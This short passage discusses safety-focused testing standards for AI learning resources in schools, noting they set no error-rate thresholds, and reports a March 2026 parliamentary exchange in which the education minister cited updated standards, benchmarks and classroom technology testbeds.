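The testing standards focus on safety and do not set a maximum error rate for answer keys or a minimum catch rate for checks. If a supplier says its product gives accurate practice, a school could still use the standards to ask how many released exercises a person has sampled and how many were faulty.

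In March 2026, a member of parliament asked the government whether it had assessed how incorrect information in AI learning resources affects children's attainment. In her reply, the education minister Olivia Bailey pointed to the updated standards, work on benchmarks and a programme of testbeds for classroom technology (Parallel Parliament, *Education*, 2026).
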